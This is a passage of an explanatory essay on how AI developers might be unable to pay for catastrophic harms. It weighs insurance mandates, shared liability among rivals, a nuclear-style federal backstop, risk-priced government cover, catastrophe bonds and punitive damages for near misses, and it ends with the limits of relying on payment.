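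A company's market value is what investors would pay for all its shares, which depends mostly on the profits they expect it to make. Victims can't collect those future profits today. The company can try to sell new shares to compensate victims, but a disaster would probably reduce what investors think it is worth.

For example, a developer might have a market value of $300 billion, with $20 billion in cash and $280 billion in expected profits. A disaster then leaves it owing $100 billion and cuts the value of its future profits to $60 billion. After spending its cash, the company would still owe $80 billion, which is more than its future profits are worth, so no sensible investor would buy new shares to cover the gap. A court could give the victims shares in a reorganized company, as in the Johns-Manville asbestos bankruptcy. But as Trout points out, much of an AI start-up's value lies in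 its employees, and California law lets them leave for a competitor.

A rich owner doesn't solve the problem either. Trout considered Elon Musk's company xAI less likely to be judgment-proof partly because Musk backed it. Musk could choose to pay xAI's debts, but under limited liability, victims normally couldn't force him to.

### Expecting a government rescue

The threat of failure is also weaker if owners expect the government to save them. Suppose a developer's owners have $100 billion at stake and face a 1% yearly chance of a ruinous accident, which they could eliminate by spending $600 million a year. Their expected loss is $1 billion a year, so the spending is worthwhile. If they expect the government to save half of their stake, their expected loss falls to $500 million a year and the spending is no longer worthwhile.

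In Trout's account, a rescue is likely only if the accident is large enough to force the government to act and the industry seems too important to lose. Trout thinks the second condition is increasingly plausible because administrations of both parties treat AI as vital to national security and the economy. But in November 2025, the White House adviser David Sacks said there would be no federal bailout for AI, since other companies would replace any that failed. That promise would be hard to keep if several developers were in trouble at once.

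A government can rescue a company without protecting its owners. In the 2009 bankruptcy of General Motors, the government kept the factories running while the old shareholders lost almost everything. Shareholders who expect this kind of rescue still have good reason to fear failure, though managers may keep their jobs and lenders may recover more than they would without it.

The government can also help a company indirectly, by paying for emergency services or aid to victims. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the companies responsible relied on the government's emergency response, but Trout found little sign that taxpayers ended up paying for it. A disaster might also turn the public against the industry. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, American nuclear companies faced stricter regulation and slower growth. Expecting that reaction could make AI developers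 more careful.

### Six proposals for paying the rest

#### Minimum assets or compulsory insurance

Before companies run a dangerous system, the government could make them show that they can pay for the harm it might cause, as Texas did with oil drillers. Shavell's work provides the economic case for this. Trout supports a narrow version that would require a few major developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual insurer. Each developer couldn't meet the requirement by setting up its own insurer.

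Trout takes the mutual insurer of the American nuclear industry as a model. It covers only plant operators that belong to an industry safety body, whose inspections affect their premiums. Trout credits this system with raising safety standards. However, operators already had liability cover from another insurer before Three Mile Island, so insurance alone didn't prevent the accident.

The strongest objection is that a requirement large enough to cover a major disaster would exclude most companies. If the government had required $20 billion in assets in 2025, Anthropic might not have qualified. A smaller requirement would let more companies qualify but leave the harms of larger disasters uncompensated. Trout's version exempts small companies to avoid burdening them, so it does nothing about the deployer with $10 million.

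#### Making rival developers pay

Friedman, a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes shared residual liability. If a developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all the damage, the other leading developers would have to cover the rest. American states use a similar system to protect the customers of failed insurance companies.

Each developer's share would depend on how risky that developer was, judged by measures such as its computing power, model size and AI revenue. Suppose a developer with $25 billion causes $125 billion of harm, and its four rivals have risk shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The rivals would cover the remaining $100 billion by paying $40 billion, $30 billion, $20 billion and $10 billion. Friedman expects the threat of such bills to make developers watch one another and share safety tools, which now bring them little profit.

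Moral hazard is a concern because a developer might take less care if its rivals will pay. Friedman answers that the rivals would pay only after the responsible company had used up its own money. Its owners would have as much to lose as they do now, and the unpaid loss would fall on rivals instead of victims. But Friedman also considers exceptions for companies whose collapse could be dangerous, for example if a less careful company might acquire their technology. Those exceptions would bring back some of the moral hazard.

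A more serious problem is that the rivals may be unable to control the company they have to pay for. In 1975, Congress made all nuclear operators contribute after a major accident at any plant, but Trout notes that they didn't create an effective system for policing each other until after Three Mile Island. Friedman's measures also reflect a developer's size more than its care, so a large, careful developer could owe more than a small, reckless one. A single disaster might bankrupt several companies that had done nothing wrong.

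#### A federal backstop like the one for nuclear power

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 is the main American precedent for dividing such losses between companies and the government. Each nuclear site carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, all reactor operators contribute up to a fixed amount, which brings the total available to roughly $16 billion. The operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress decides whether to provide more.

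Trout has argued in earlier work that this system holds lessons for AI. Insurers under the Act are prepared to send staff and emergency money to victims, who wouldn't have to wait years for a court to decide who was at fault. A backstop might also make private insurance easier to obtain, because each insurer would know the most it could lose. Anthropic has warned investors that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI accident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

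The main objection to capping liability is that it subsidises dangerous activity. The industry pays nothing for damage above the cap, much as the owners of a judgment-proof firm pay nothing for damage beyond the firm's assets. No American nuclear accident has reached the cap. Insurers paid only about $71 million over Three Mile Island. In 2016, Japan's government estimated the cost of the Fukushima nuclear disaster at roughly $190 billion, including dismantling the plant. That is about 12 times what the American system could pay.

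#### Government cover with a price that depends on risk

Trout also proposes that the government charge for the protection it already provides informally. The government would openly become the insurer of last resort for AI disasters too large for private insurers, and each developer would pay a fee based on its risk. If a developer had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm that nobody else would cover, its annual fee would be $1 billion. Halving the risk would save it $500 million a year. The government could spend the fees on safety research even if no disaster happened.

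This is the only one of the six proposals that would make developers pay in advance for the largest harms, but the fee depends on the chance of such a harm, which nobody knows. If the chance were really 1 in 100, the fee should be $10 billion. Even for nuclear power, which had a longer record, the government's and insurers' estimates in the 1970s differed by a factor of 50.

Developers would also press for low fees. The federal flood insurance programme charged many homeowners less than their risk justified, and in 2017 Congress cancelled $16 billion of its debt. An underpriced AI fee could be worse than no fee, because developers would have an official promise of rescue and pay too little for it.

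#### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers already use catastrophe bonds to pass the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes to investors. Investors put money into a fund and receive interest. If a specified disaster happens, some or all of their money goes towards the losses. Otherwise they get it back. In 2025, Daniel Reti and Gabriel Weil proposed using these bonds for AI. Investors would demand more interest from a developer they considered dangerous, so the developer could save money by becoming safer.

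The bond's money is already in the fund when disaster strikes, so victims can be paid even if the developer goes bankrupt. If the bond pays whenever a specified event occurs, victims may not need to prove that anyone was careless. But the event has to be defined in advance, which is much harder for an AI disaster than for a hurricane. The World Bank's pandemic bonds paid out nearly $200 million for the coronavirus, but only in April 2020, after it had spread around the world.

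Investors also like hurricane bonds because a storm in Florida has little effect on their other investments. A major AI disaster could make the stock market fall, so investors would probably demand much more interest on bonds that covered one. The market for catastrophe bonds is small too, and all those outstanding in 2025 were worth less than half the damage from Hurricane Katrina.

#### Punitive damages for near misses

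Weil, a law professor, has also proposed that courts add punitive damages when a small accident shows that a developer risked a catastrophe too large for it to pay for. The developer would then pay for that risk while it still had money, even though the catastrophe had not happened.

Suppose a developer with $50 billion has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. It would be unable to pay for $950 billion of that harm, so its expected unpaid harm is $95 million a year. If a near miss that reveals the risk is 100 times as likely as the catastrophe, punitive damages of $9.5 billion for each near miss would add that $95 million to the developer's expected annual costs. This would correct the developer's incentive even though no court could collect the full $1 trillion.

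American law would probably not allow such an award if the near miss had done only $10 million of actual harm. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, which suggests a limit below $100 million here. Courts also usually reserve punitive damages for reckless or malicious conduct. And the threat of a $9.5 billion award would give companies a strong reason to hide near misses, the events that regulators and other developers most need to know about.

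Marchand's study offers slight support for using punitive damages as a deterrent. Toxic releases per facility were about 60% higher than expected three years after a state capped punitive damages. But releases already seemed to be about 18% higher two years before a cap took effect, so the caps may not explain the whole difference.

### The case against relying on payment

All six proposals could make it harder for small companies to compete. A $1 million safety audit would cost a company with $10 million a tenth of its assets, while a large developer could easily afford it. If small companies leave, more deployers will depend on the same few models, which makes shared failures more dangerous. Exempting small companies would protect competition, but they are the least able to pay for the harm they cause. It might be better to base exemptions on what a system can do, since a small firm's scheduling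 tool is less dangerous than an agent that controls a chemical plant.

Larger payments may also have little effect on the people running the biggest developers. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash to cover accidents. This is only an intuition, but overconfidence and the race to be first could well matter more to them than a distant lawsuit. Someone who is sure a system is safe will expect to pay nothing, however large the damages would be.

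Most of these proposals also require someone to establish what went wrong. Friedman accepts that shared liability would do little if courts rarely found developers responsible. After a cyberattack or an engineered disease, investigators might never learn which model the attacker used.

Money can't repair some harms, such as a death or the loss of privacy when therapy notes are stolen. If AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. Trout agrees that no company could insure against extinction, but hopes that measures against smaller catastrophes would also reduce the risk of extinction. They would do so only if smaller catastrophes and extinction have similar causes.

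For harms like these, only rules that apply before the harm happens are useful. A government could require safety tests before release, limit who can use the most dangerous capabilities, or order a developer to switch a system off. California took Cruise's driverless cars off the road without waiting for the company to run out of money. Such rules can also fail. Friedman warns that AI changes faster than regulators can respond, and that a rule covering only models above a certain size would miss a smaller model that later became just as dangerous.
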